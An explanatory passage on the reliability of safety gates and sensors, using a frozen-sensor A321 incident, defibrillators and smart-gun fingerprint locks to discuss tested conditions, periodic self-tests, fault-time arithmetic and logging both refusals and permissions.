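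The frozen sensors on the A321 showed 4.5°, a normal angle, so a check on single readings would have missed them. But the reading stayed the same for an hour and a half while the aircraft climbed, turned and descended, which a check on how readings change over time could have caught. An attacker can also make a false input that closely resembles ordinary ones, so a system that detects unfamiliar inputs still needs testing against spoofing.

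### Staying within tested conditions

Another approach is to use a gate only in conditions where it has been tested. Ordinary defibrillators, for example, analyse the heart rhythm only when the rescuer pauses compressions. The pause reduces both kinds of error but interrupts treatment.

With other gates, restricting use to tested conditions leaves the user with the problem. If a manufacturer has tested a fingerprint lock only with dry hands, it could tell owners not to rely on the lock in the rain, but an owner attacked in the rain would still have a gun that may not fire. Making the lock open whenever it detects water would reduce those refusals, but a thief could then unlock the gun by wetting the sensor. A warning in the manual neither reduces refusals nor helps a thief, though it may persuade some people to choose a different gun.

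### Testing the sensor and recording its decisions

A self-test finds faults before someone needs the gate, so that the owner can repair it or the default state can take over. If faults appear at random at a low rate λ and the gate tests itself at intervals of T, an undetected fault is present for roughly this share of the time:

λ × T / 2

A sensor that breaks once in ten years on average will have a hidden fault about 5% of the time if it is tested yearly, and 0.4% of the time if it is tested monthly. More frequent tests therefore reduce the errors that hidden faults cause, whether those are permitting dangerous actions or blocking safe ones. But a test can wrongly report a fault, and a gate that blocks by default will then refuse legitimate actions even though its sensor works.

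Self-tests can't find a fault that hasn't happened yet. All three of the A321's sensors worked normally at take-off, and two froze about eight minutes later. The manufacturer examined those two afterwards and found no damage or defect that explained the blockage, so they would have passed tests both before and after the flight.

Recordings can reveal such faults. The A321's flight recorder stored 823 types of data, which let investigators reconstruct each sensor's readings. The BFU also obtained analyses of data from other flights to find out how often sensors had wrongly given a constant reading.

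A gate should record both refusals and permissions, with the sensor readings, the score, the threshold and whether the default state made the decision. If a smart gun refuses someone and then recognises the owner two seconds later, the first decision was probably a false refusal. A manufacturer that records only permissions will find false permissions but not false refusals, and may keep making the lock stricter without noticing how many owners it shuts out. The records still need labels from another source, because a refusal with no further attempt could mean that a thief gave up or that the owner was killed.
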